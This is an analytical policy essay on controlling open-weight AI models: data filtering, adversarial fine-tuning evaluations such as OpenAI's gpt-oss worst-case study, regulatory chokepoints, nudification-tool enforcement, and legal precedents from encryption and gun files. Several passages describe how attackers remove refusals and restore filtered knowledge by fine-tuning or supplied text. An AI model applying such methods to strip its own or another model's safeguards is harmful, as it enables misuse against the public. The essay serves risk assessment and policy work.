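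A more serious limit is that a filtered model can use information it never learned if someone includes it in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract, and an agent program with a search tool could fetch such texts itself. Adding a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics blocked this use of supplied text, but no defence the team tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The team notes that if a search engine can find the material, a person could find it without the model. This is only partly reassuring, because a capable model can also explain a paper and help when an experiment goes wrong.

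Later results are mixed. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the strictly filtered model and, at one setting, got it above 60% on WMDP-Bio in about 126 steps. At a gentler setting, 510 steps were not enough. The two studies are hard to compare because O'Brien's team had stopped training the unfiltered model at about 50% on the same test, so part of the jump to 60% may have come from learning how to handle the questions. Still, O'Brien and colleagues had warned that stronger attacks than theirs probably existed.

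Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in reverse on some of the removed text, making the model worse at predicting it. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many millions of tokens this took. It also includes two rival methods: filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, and "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge after training.

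| Model size (parameters) | Filtering documents | Filtering tokens | Filtering documents, then unlearning | Filtering documents with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The advantage of suppression over filtering alone grew from 3-fold in the smallest model to 20-fold in the largest. If it kept growing with size, it might become a real obstacle in a model like Kimi K3, which is about 2,700 times larger than the largest of these, but nobody has tested this. The protection is weak in absolute terms, because 2.09 million tokens is only about as much text as 15 or 20 books.

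*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) gives a more hopeful assessment of the middle column. It argues that a developer could restore filtered knowledge fairly efficiently in a version restricted to trusted users, while an adversary would still need substantial resources to do so. Glarou and Jaggi's figure of at most 230,000 tokens suggests that an adversary would need few resources for small models.

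*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes another way to get two versions from one training run. The developer confines the dangerous knowledge to one part of the weights during training and deletes that part before publication. So far this has worked only in models with up to 254 million parameters. According to the paper, the method is also likely to share filtering's weakness when somebody supplies the knowledge in the prompt.

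Some developers of biological models already rely on filtering training data. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning Evo 2 on the excluded genomes can improve some of its potentially dangerous abilities, though nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have performed.

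Filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole field. Casper and colleagues conclude that it gives durable protection against broad scientific knowledge, but not against narrow topics or tendencies such as producing toxic text. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same skills. This is a large gap because governments have better evidence that open models are catching up in hacking than in any other ability.

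### Testing the model an attacker would make

If no safeguard is sure to last, a developer can assess how dangerous the model would be without any. OpenAI did this before publishing gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier developers had tested the version they were about to release, not the one a determined attacker would use.

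The team imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods. They first cut the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero without harming its other abilities. They then trained one version, which could use a web browser, to be as good as possible at biology, and another to be as good as possible at hacking.

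Under OpenAI's internal rules, a model reaches the "High" level of danger in biology if it gives novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had rated below High. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and scored lower on the rest. The nonprofit SecureBio ran further tests and found the two about equal. In hacking, the altered model scored below o3 on everything except the simulated networks, where both failed completely unless they had hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in either field.

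A test like this can show that a model is too dangerous to publish, but not that it is safe. If the altered gpt-oss had reached the High level, OpenAI would have known that an attacker could get there too. Because it didn't, OpenAI knew only that one skilled team had failed with the data and tools it had. Wallace and colleagues say that their training data was limited and their tools simple, and that restoring the filtered documents might have achieved more. The result also dates from August 2025, and anyone can combine the same model file with agent programs and training methods developed since.

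Even so, testing a model under hostile fine-tuning is far more informative than counting its refusals. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats such testing as necessary before any open-weight release and calls for auditors to have full access to the weights. OpenAI's study was voluntary, and Özcan and colleagues object that the company judged the results by its own rules without outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable models within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

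### Marginal risk

OpenAI also asked how much risk gpt-oss added beyond that of other open models. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues had proposed this measure, called marginal risk, in 2024 as the way to judge open models.

OpenAI decided to publish gpt-oss partly because it found that, on most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near the same level. The comparison was cautious in that OpenAI had fine-tuned only its own model for harm, so it probably underestimated what attackers could do with the others and overestimated what gpt-oss would add.

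But the baseline for such a comparison changes as new models come out. During OpenAI's study, two of the rival models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis. Hacking tests from 2026 show the effect more clearly. On the browser flaws that UK AISI and CAISI used, GLM-5.2 scored 24% and Kimi K3, a month later, scored 32%, which raised the baseline by eight percentage points. Another model with a score of 32%, published in August, would have added nothing to the baseline, although it would have been just as useful to a criminal.

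Small improvements can therefore add up. If ten developers each publish a model three points better than the last, each can truthfully say that its model added little, but together they have raised the level by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues saw this danger and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. A fixed limit on the capabilities of published models would catch the tenth release even if its marginal risk was small.

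Marginal risk is a sound measure of what a single release changes, but it gives every developer a reason to wait for someone else to release first. Under a fixed capability limit, however, withholding a model that exceeds the limit protects hardly anyone once another developer has released an equally capable one. The same is true of filtering, because if one laboratory removes dangerous biology from its model, an attacker can use a rival's unfiltered model instead.

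### The decision to publish

Casper and colleagues recommend staged deployment, which lets a developer learn about a model while still controlling access to it. The developer first offers the model as a service, watches how people misuse it, and changes its safeguards or its plans before publishing the weights. Özcan and colleagues would add stricter conditions for more capable models. Both proposals depend on the developer being able to halt the release.

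The best protection researchers have tested under attack held out for 17 hours on two chips, and it didn't stop people from supplying the missing knowledge themselves. Until something much stronger exists, a developer should assume that anything a model can do after hostile fine-tuning will be available to everyone who downloads it. The decision to publish is then the developer's last effective control. A company that is unsure can wait a month and publish later, but it can't undo publication.

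## Who can still be regulated once a model is public

Once a model is public, its developer can no longer control it, but most people who use it still depend on another company to host the file, rent them the computers that run it, or sell them a product built on it. The third premise of the case against regulation is that development is too dispersed for anyone's compliance to be enough. For a model that is already public, whether this premise holds depends on these companies and their customers.

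### Sites that host the weights

A law could require a site such as Hugging Face to take down particular models, check who uploads them and answer complaints. Australia already regulates such sites through its online safety regulator, eSafety. eSafety's *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025) lists "model distribution platforms" as a separate category. According to eSafety's guidance (2026) on the related industry standards, a site may have to enforce a policy against child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material, act on users' reports, and require its users to reduce the risk that a model will produce such material.

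In November 2025 eSafety announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms of service after the regulator raised concerns, so the company has complied at least formally. Australians had downloaded models from sites of this kind and used them to make sexual images of real children.

Hugging Face still hosted tools that make sexual deepfakes despite its new terms. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, gave the site's nine most popular image-editing tools as of 25 June 2026 an AI-generated picture of a woman and asked for the same pose and face "but topless". Seven of the nine complied, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that 3% of tools had any moderation.

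These tools ran on Hugging Face's own site, in a section called Spaces, so the company could have switched them off. It has less power over model weights, because deleting a file leaves earlier copies in circulation, and people can pass those on by file sharing. A site can block exact copies by comparing digital fingerprints, but any change to the weights, even rounding the numbers, produces a new fingerprint, and then somebody has to notice that it is the same model.

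Sites in countries that don't want the rule are the least likely to comply. Alibaba runs a model-sharing site in China called ModelScope, and an American order to remove a Chinese model would have no force there.

### Cloud firms and the memory a model needs

A downloaded model is useful only if its owner can get the hardware to run it. To answer at a normal speed, a system has to hold all of the model's weights in the memory of its accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI.

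At four bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1,400 gigabytes. A common type of accelerator has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing the weights alone takes 18 accelerators, and each conversation requires additional working memory. Servers often hold eight accelerators, so in practice an operator would use three servers with 24 accelerators in total, leaving about 520 gigabytes for conversations.

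Hardly any individuals own such equipment, and most companies don't either, so most users of the largest open models depend on a cloud firm. But the hardware is easy to rent. If an accelerator cost $3 an hour, 24 of them would cost $72 an hour, which would deter a hobbyist but not a criminal gang. A user willing to accept much slower answers can also keep the weights in ordinary memory, which is cheaper.

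Smaller models can run without the cloud. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has roughly 120 billion parameters, which take up about 60 gigabytes at four bits each and fit on one accelerator. A model with 8 billion parameters needs 4 gigabytes, which fits in a laptop's memory. A rule for cloud firms would not cover either model when run this way, and the models that fit on one machine become more capable every year.

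How much a cloud firm can do also depends on what it sells. Some firms offer a named open model as a service, so they have as much control over its use as a closed model's developer has. Others rent out bare machines, and they know who is paying and how heavily the chips are used, but normally not whose model weights are loaded.

The usual proposal for bare machines is to require the firm to verify its customers' identities and keep records, as banks must. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that this is harder for running models than for training them. A large training run is a long job for one big customer, whereas use consists of huge numbers of small requests, many sent by software. Inspecting each request would also intrude on users' privacy.

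Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI while it is in use. For 15 of them, a major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially. But that readiness depends on the host cooperating and the user having no more than moderate skill. Ansari rated none of the 20 as adequate against a host with the resources of a state. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement, since a second person checked only seven of them and agreed on five.

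A user can remove a model's built-in controls by fine-tuning it, as the experiments on safeguards showed, but controls on the platform can survive. For example, a cloud firm's separate filter on every answer still works after a user has trained away the model's refusals. This protection lasts only until the user moves the model to a different machine.

### Businesses that build on open models

Regulators have the most power over ordinary companies. A law could forbid these companies to use unapproved models, or require them to test their products and add the filters and logs that an open model lacks. Most would obey, because they have assets to lose and customers who ask about compliance.

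Many companies already check models before using them, or have lawyers who advise them to. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for companies from the law firm Cooley, advises them to read the licence, find out who owns the developer, and confirm that neither the developer nor the model is under trade restrictions. It also recommends a contingency plan in case new rules make the model unavailable. A company that runs an open model on its own machines is responsible for security and monitoring, often without a supplier's promise to cover legal claims. If it kept using a model after a ban, it would probably face the consequences alone.

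A ban would therefore remove a model from banks, hospitals and large software firms fairly quickly. Small startups would be harder to check, as would companies that don't know which model they are using, since a supplier can fine-tune Qwen, rename it and sell it inside a customer-service product. Cooley advises companies to trace a model's history "to the extent possible", particularly if it has been modified or came through an intermediary. A law could make suppliers disclose the base model, but inspectors would still need a way to catch those who lied.

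### Payment firms, app stores and search engines

A business built on an open model also needs customers and a way to charge them. Payment firms, app stores and search engines can cut it off from both without touching the weights.

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, propose making more use of this. They studied sexual deepfakes, which are fake intimate images of real people, and found that about one in six women in the European Parliament appeared in or in connection with them. They want app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain name registrars to be required to check their customers, and to be liable if they fail to prevent abuse.

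App stores seem able to keep out the most blatant products. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation, looked for apps made specifically to turn photos into nudes and found none in Apple's or Google's store, but a Google search immediately turned up pages that listed and promoted websites doing the same thing. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* (2026) nevertheless describes app stores as often the main route to these apps. The two sources may cover different products, because a general photo editor can undress people without advertising it.

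Search engines are slower to act. Authorities seized the domain of the deepfake site CFAKE in June 2026. When Shultz and colleagues searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament in late September, Google still returned links to that domain for ten of them. The links included the politicians' names, though the images were gone.

Payment firms are probably the biggest threat to a commercial operator. If Visa and Mastercard refuse to serve a website, it can switch to cryptocurrency, but it will lose casual customers who don't have any. Payment firms can't put this pressure on someone who gives a tool away or runs a model at home.

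### The individual user

Governments can forbid people to use a model in certain ways, but they usually learn of an offence only after it has done harm. Shultz and colleagues note that people who make deepfakes are often hard to identify, and that victims have to find and report the images themselves. When someone runs a small model offline, no company has a log of it, so the police have to rely on the methods they use for other crimes, such as interviewing witnesses and seizing computers.

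It can even be unclear whether an AI law applies to such a person. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, interprets the new EU ban on sexual deepfake tools as covering private individuals. But the regulation's ban on use refers to "deployers", and the AI Act generally exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. Ordinary criminal law may apply under either reading.

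### The dispute over a ban

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that safety reviews mean little unless a government can ban the models that fail them. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks such a ban would work on open models too, because people get weights from platforms like Hugging Face or run them on servers at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law applies to all of these companies. MacCarthy expects that a banned model would still circulate on the dark web but would have little appeal there for ordinary companies and users.

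MacCarthy quotes the opposite view from Tony Peng, who writes about AI. Peng argues that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding American companies and researchers while "bad actors abroad would simply download them."

Both can be right, because MacCarthy is mostly describing ordinary use and Peng the worst user. Suppose a million people use a model and a ban makes 99% of them give it up. If the harm comes from many people doing something because it is easy, such as sending scam messages or making fake nude images of classmates, the ban prevents most of it. But 10,000 people still have the model. If one skilled person could use it to start an epidemic, the ban reduces that risk by much less than 99%, because someone with that aim is unlikely to give the model up.

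MacCarthy goes too far in claiming that bad actors "would have to" go through such a platform or cloud firm. That is roughly true of a newly published model the size of Kimi K3, at least for fast and heavy use, but false of a 4-gigabyte file that thousands of people already have. MacCarthy compares the ban to gun control, which governments enforce even though some criminals stay armed. The comparison works for ordinary use, but somebody has to manufacture each gun, whereas copying a model costs almost nothing.

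Both sides recognise that other countries pose a problem. MacCarthy identifies companies and computing facilities outside American jurisdiction as the real gap and hopes to close it through cooperation with China. That would be hard to achieve, since Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba are all Chinese. Without it, a US ban could still affect what American companies and their customers use, though it would also hurt them.

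### Sexual deepfakes

Governments are already trying to enforce rules against using open models for "nudification", which turns a photo of a clothed person into a realistic fake nude. The technology would seem nearly impossible to control, because open image models such as Stable Diffusion run on a single home computer and anyone can fine-tune them to do this.

Yet many people use a nudification website instead of running a downloaded model themselves. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that the ten most-visited sites had more than 38 million visits in October 2026, including 6.3 million from the EU. The operators of these sites need web hosting, search traffic and income, which exposes them to regulation in a way that a person with a downloaded model is not.

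Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban covers "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of these systems (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

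The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bars providers from offering tools intended to produce such images. They may offer a general image generator that could foreseeably produce them, but only with reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards must account for foreseeable ways of getting around them "without significant technical modification". The developer of an open model must therefore guard against prompts designed to evade the safeguards, but perhaps not against fine-tuning. The regulation doesn't settle whether a cheap fine-tune, like the one that removed Llama 2's refusals for under $200, is a significant modification.

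*Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) explains that when somebody strips the safeguards from an open model, the law treats the result as a new system and holds that person liable for it. AlgorithmWatch, a civil-society group, had warned that making the original developers liable for every conceivable abuse would paralyse open research and leave the market to a few large corporations.

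The legal position of hosting sites is less certain. Alexandersson notes that the AI Act's usual exemption for open-source software does not cover banned systems, but it is unclear whether sharing weights alone counts as providing a system. Hugging Face may therefore face more legal risk from the tools that run in Spaces than from the files it stores.

On the morning the ban took effect, Mantzarlis found that nine of the ten biggest sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the only one that seemed to have gone offline was governed by Estonian law. One morning is too short to judge enforcement, but the operators had known about the ban since July, and the prospect of a huge fine evidently did not persuade nine of them to leave.

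This is partly because national authorities handle much of the enforcement, and some countries have barely set theirs up. Germany's Federal Network Agency received more than 40 new posts for its AI work, Köver reports. Ireland's AI office was five months old. Austria had not named an authority, as the country's Green party complained that day (Grüne, 2026).

The European Commission used a separate law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, to ask Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification tools off their services. Mantzarlis found that nudification sites relied on mainstream companies, including Google and Cloudflare, which helps websites stay online. At least two of the sites sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, can't recall a model it has already released, but Cloudflare and Google can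 stop serving the sites.

Australia has had more success, at least within its borders. Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner closed investigation into technology company* records that the regulator, eSafety, opened a case in September 2025 against a firm whose nudification services drew about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. Companies that breach the country's codes face penalties of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. The firm blocked Australian users, and eSafety closed the case. The firm's visitors may have gone elsewhere, and eSafety later had to act against another major service. Its announcement of that action stressed its firm line on operators unwilling to cooperate.

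Even a well-staffed authority would find it hard to prove that a site breaks the EU's rule. Many sites ask users to tick a box confirming that the person in the photo has consented. Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a photorealistic AI-generated face, to avoid harming anyone. None rejected the picture because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. But the ban protects identifiable real people, so an operator could argue that accepting an invented face doesn't break it. Mantzarlis suggests giving regulators full access to how the sites process photos, or a legal way to test them with real pictures donated by volunteers.

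## What earlier attempts to control published code achieved

Long before anyone published a language model's weights, governments and copyright owners tried to control other kinds of published code. Encryption programs, tools for copying films and music, files for printing guns and a program for hiding cryptocurrency payments all spread to people whom no regulator could list. These cases test the third premise, that no one's compliance would be enough, because the authorities tried to impose controls anyway each time.

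### Encryption

During the Cold War the United States classed encryption software as a munition, so anyone sending it abroad needed a licence from the State Department. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting email and files, for free. Other people posted it on the internet, and it soon reached users abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years on suspicion of exporting a munition, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

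US export rules treated the same code differently on paper and on disk. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of a cryptography textbook by Bruce Schneier that contained printed source code, but ruled that a floppy disk of that code was a munition. PGP's supporters used this distinction to export the source code of later versions as books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

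The controls worked on foreigners who didn't go looking for strong encryption. Shoppers used whatever came with their computers, though a spy could still download PGP. Netscape offered Americans a browser with 128-bit keys but gave foreigners one with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1997 a Berkeley student with about 250 computers found one in three and a half hours. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key would have taken about 3 × 10^26 times as long.

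The weak keys also caused harm after the rules ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade encryption, which developers had never removed from their software.

Two academics challenged the controls in court. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley, won before the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in 1999. Two of the three judges held that cryptographers' source code is speech and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a government restriction imposed before publication. But the court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, so it never became binding. The other challenger was a law professor who wanted to put encryption programs on a course website. In his case, *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that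 the First Amendment protects source code.

By then the government was already relaxing its controls. A 1999 survey from George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, and American firms complained of lost sales. In January 2000 the Commerce Department, which had taken over the controls, let people put encryption source code online without a licence if they told the government where it was.

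### Films and music

The film industry did better in court. Films on DVD are scrambled, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans the distribution of tools that get around such protection. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, helped release DeCSS, a program that unscrambled DVDs. Eight studios sued Eric Corley, whose magazine had posted it. In *Universal v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order that forbade the magazine to post DeCSS or knowingly link to it. The judges accepted that code is speech, but they thought the order targeted what the program did when run, regardless of the ideas it expressed.

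Protesters printed the code on T-shirts, and two programmers at MIT wrote a version of the unscrambling step in 472 bytes, about the length of a short paragraph. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen. Tools like DeCSS are still easy to find, but companies could not build a business on them. When RealNetworks began selling a DVD copier in 2008, a judge halted sales within about a week. In *Matthew Green v. DOJ*, a computer science professor and an inventor asked the courts to strike down the law's bans entirely on free-speech grounds, and a federal appeals court refused in 2024.

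Napster, which started in 1999, let people copy songs from each other's computers, but its own servers held the index of who had which song. It had about 26 million users at its peak. Marilyn Hall Patel, the judge who had first ruled that Bernstein's code was speech, ordered Napster to block the record companies' music, and it shut down in July 2001. BitTorrent came out the same month. Its users share a file in pieces with each other, with no company running the transfers, and nobody has managed to shut it down. Meta's leaked LLaMA weights spread through it in 2023.

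Record companies sued about 35,000 people before they abandoned that campaign in 2008. Blocking websites seems to have worked better, but only when many sites were blocked at once. In 2012 courts made British internet providers block The Pirate Bay, the biggest piracy site, and Brett Danaher and colleagues (2020) found that its users went to other pirate sites. When the providers had to block 53 sites in 2014, their users increased their visits to legal subscription services by 7 to 12%. If Hugging Face were the only site to remove a model, the removal would probably have as little effect as the 2012 block.

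### Files for printing guns

In May 2013 Cody Wilson's organisation, Defense Distributed, published files for the Liberator, a plastic pistol that anyone with a suitable 3D printer could make. The State Department ordered Wilson to take the files down (Blackman, 2020, *The Right to Code and Share Arms*). By then people had downloaded them more than 100,000 times.

Defense Distributed sued in 2015 and won a settlement in 2018 that would have let it publish its code for 3D-printed guns, but several states went to court to stop it. That July, New Jersey's attorney general threatened legal action if the group kept publishing the files for the state's residents (Courthouse News Service, *Third Circuit backs New Jersey's crackdown on 3D-printed gun code*, 2026). The state then made it a crime to give such files to anyone except a licensed gun manufacturer (*Is Code Protected Speech?*, 2026). On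 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit ruled for New Jersey.

Printed gun designs improved while the litigation continued. The Liberator fired one shot at a time, but in 2020 a designer in Germany released the FGC-9, a semi-automatic carbine that people can build without any regulated gun parts. Rebels in Myanmar have used it in combat. People who made guns have faced punishment more often than people who shared files. In 2014, for example, a Japanese court sentenced a man to two years in prison for printing working guns.

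The effect of the restrictions on ordinary use is hard to judge, because printing a reliable gun takes skill and most Americans who want a gun can buy one. Physical parts are easier to control than published code. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a federal rule that treats some kits of part-finished components as firearms, so their sellers need licences and must run background checks on buyers.

### Tornado Cash

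Tornado Cash is the closest of the four to a system with nobody in charge. It runs on Ethereum, a public ledger on which anyone can trace payments between accounts. Users pay a fixed sum into a shared pool and later withdraw it to a new account, using a mathematical proof that shows they made one of the deposits but not which one. The pools are smart contracts, programs that the Ethereum network runs automatically, and in 2020 the developers gave up their power to change them.

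In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash because criminals, including North Korean hackers, had laundered money through it. The sanctions barred Americans from dealing with it and listed its website and some of its account addresses, according to Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024). GitHub, the main site for sharing source code, removed the project. Matthew Green, the professor who was already challenging the copy-protection law, reposted a copy.

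Tornado Cash's contracts kept running, but far fewer people used them. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that transaction volume and user diversity fell immediately and stayed lower. The North Korean hackers were harder to deter. They moved to another mixer, and after the authorities seized it, the analytics firm Elliptic traced stolen money going back into Tornado Cash in March 2024.

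The sanctions on Tornado Cash failed in court. Six users sued, and in *Van Loon v. Treasury* the Fifth Circuit held in November 2024 that the Treasury could sanction only property. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024), the court thought the unchangeable contracts were not property because nobody can own them or stop others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

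However, a Dutch court sentenced one of the developers, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years for money laundering in 2024. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions. Storm's lawyers said he had written software and never controlled anyone's money. Prosecutors pointed to the website he helped run and the profits he made. Bitcoin Fog, an older mixer, was a simpler case because its operator held customers' money. An appeals court upheld the operator's conviction in September 2026 (Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*).

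### Who complied and who was punished

In all four cases, anyone determined enough could still get the code. How many people used it depended mostly on businesses, and those with something to lose obeyed the rule even when they disliked it. The third premise is therefore wrong about ordinary use and roughly right about determined users. The dispute between MacCarthy and Peng over banning open models reached the same conclusion.

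Publishing code alone rarely led to punishment. Prosecutors never charged Zimmermann, and Norway acquitted Johansen. The people convicted over Bitcoin Fog and Tornado Cash had run a service or made money from one. A laboratory that posts its weights and sells nothing is in a position more like Zimmermann's than Storm's, so existing criminal law may hardly apply to it. A legislature that wants to hold such a laboratory accountable would have to regulate the release itself, as New Jersey did with gun files.

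### How far the comparison with software holds

Model weights are much bigger than any of this code, but their size does little to prevent copying. At four bits per parameter, each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters could be printed as a single character, filling more than 900 million pages. The whole file still takes only a little over three hours to download over a connection of one gigabit per second.

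Outsiders have more difficulty making the next version of an open-weight model than of a program like PGP. One programmer wrote PGP, and anyone who had its source code could improve it. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) point out in *Open-Access AI* that open-source programmers can also take a project in a new direction, as Apple did when it built the core of its operating system partly from university code. People who have a model's weights but not its training data can't do that. The article gives the example of Llama 2, which even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have turned into Llama 3.

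That example proves less than it seems to. DeepSeek and Moonshot surpassed Llama without Meta's data by training their own models from scratch, but this took a great deal of money and computing power, which Zimmermann did not need. Suppressing a published model would be like suppressing DeCSS, but stopping the next one would mean influencing a company before it finishes the model. The nearest precedent for that is Netscape's 40-bit browser. The US government never got rid of PGP, but for several years it determined what Netscape, then the leading browser company, shipped to most of the world.

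AI models also become outdated faster than encryption programs. PGP from the 1990s was good enough for years, but most people want a better model within months and depend on a developer to publish one. This dependence helps governments slow the spread of new abilities, but it doesn't affect the abilities of models that have already been released.

Foreign competition helped defeat the controls on encryption, and the strongest open-weight developers today are Chinese, which is a reason not to rely on controlling the next release. Before controlling an emerging technology, US officials must by law consider how far other countries have developed it, what the control would do to development at home, and how well it would limit the technology's spread abroad (Cremean, 2025). Cremean's *AI Export Controls* concludes that many controls on AI software would be ineffective. Khawam (2026), in *How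 Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The chips needed for a large training run are a possible chokepoint that encryption lacked.

### Whether weights are speech

Even a control that would work must comply with the US Constitution. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and the encryption cases gave developers reason to think that it covers code, though it is less clear whether it covers model weights.

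Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that the First Amendment mostly doesn't protect the distribution of weights. People use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. People don't download Kimi K3 to read its trillions of numbers, which were set by the training process rather than written by anyone at Moonshot. On this view, a government may regulate weights much as it regulates other products.

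An essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that language models have a strong claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity, though it admits that the point is contestable. Developers could add that researchers study weights to learn how models work, so publishing them shares a scientific result. This is the best argument for treating weights like Bernstein's program, but it supports access for researchers better than it supports a right to give the weights to everyone.

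The latest ruling on gun files is consistent with either view. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Third Circuit accepted that the First Amendment can protect code, but found that Defense Distributed had not supplied enough facts to show that its files were expressive. A developer of model weights would probably struggle to meet that standard too.

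The court refused a rehearing in April, and in August 2026 the group asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Defense Distributed (2026) argues that appeals courts now disagree, and asks whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". If the justices took the case and said yes, the ruling would protect model weights only if they count as communicative, which Rozenshtein disputes.

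Winning that point would not make weights immune from regulation. If a court thought a law restricted weights because of the ideas in them, it would apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule. If it thought the law was aimed at what a model can do, it would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, the easier test that the film studios passed in *Corley*. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* expects rules on hazardous capabilities to survive because AI output is generally not protected human expression, so courts would review such rules deferentially, often under intermediate scrutiny.

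Chinese developers could not rely on the First Amendment, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under it. An American who wanted to download their models could still claim a right to receive information, which the Court recognised in 1965 in a case about communist pamphlets sent by post.

### What a licensing scheme would need

American courts distrust licences to publish more than any other kind of restriction on speech. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let judges shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper. The justices preferred to let people publish and face the consequences afterwards. Punishment after publication works badly for model weights, because nobody can recall them, but *Near* also let governments block publication in exceptional cases, such as the sailing dates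 of troopships in wartime.

In 1979 a federal judge relied on that exception to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. Even where the law allows a prior restraint, it works only until someone else publishes the same information.

Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any scheme for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. This is a sensible precaution, because if Congress left the protections out and a court later decided that weights are speech, the court could strike down the whole scheme, as the Ninth Circuit did with the encryption rules.

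The Supreme Court described the usual protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time. To block a film, the censor must go to court and prove that the law doesn't protect the film, and the court must rule promptly. The judges in *Bernstein* objected that the encryption rules lacked such limits and gave officials almost unlimited discretion.

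An article in War on the Rocks recommends similar limits on emergency powers over frontier models: written decisions, strict deadlines, proportionate measures and court review, with the burden of proof on the government throughout. Anthropic would have had a much stronger basis for responding to the Commerce Department's letter in June 2026 if those conditions had applied.

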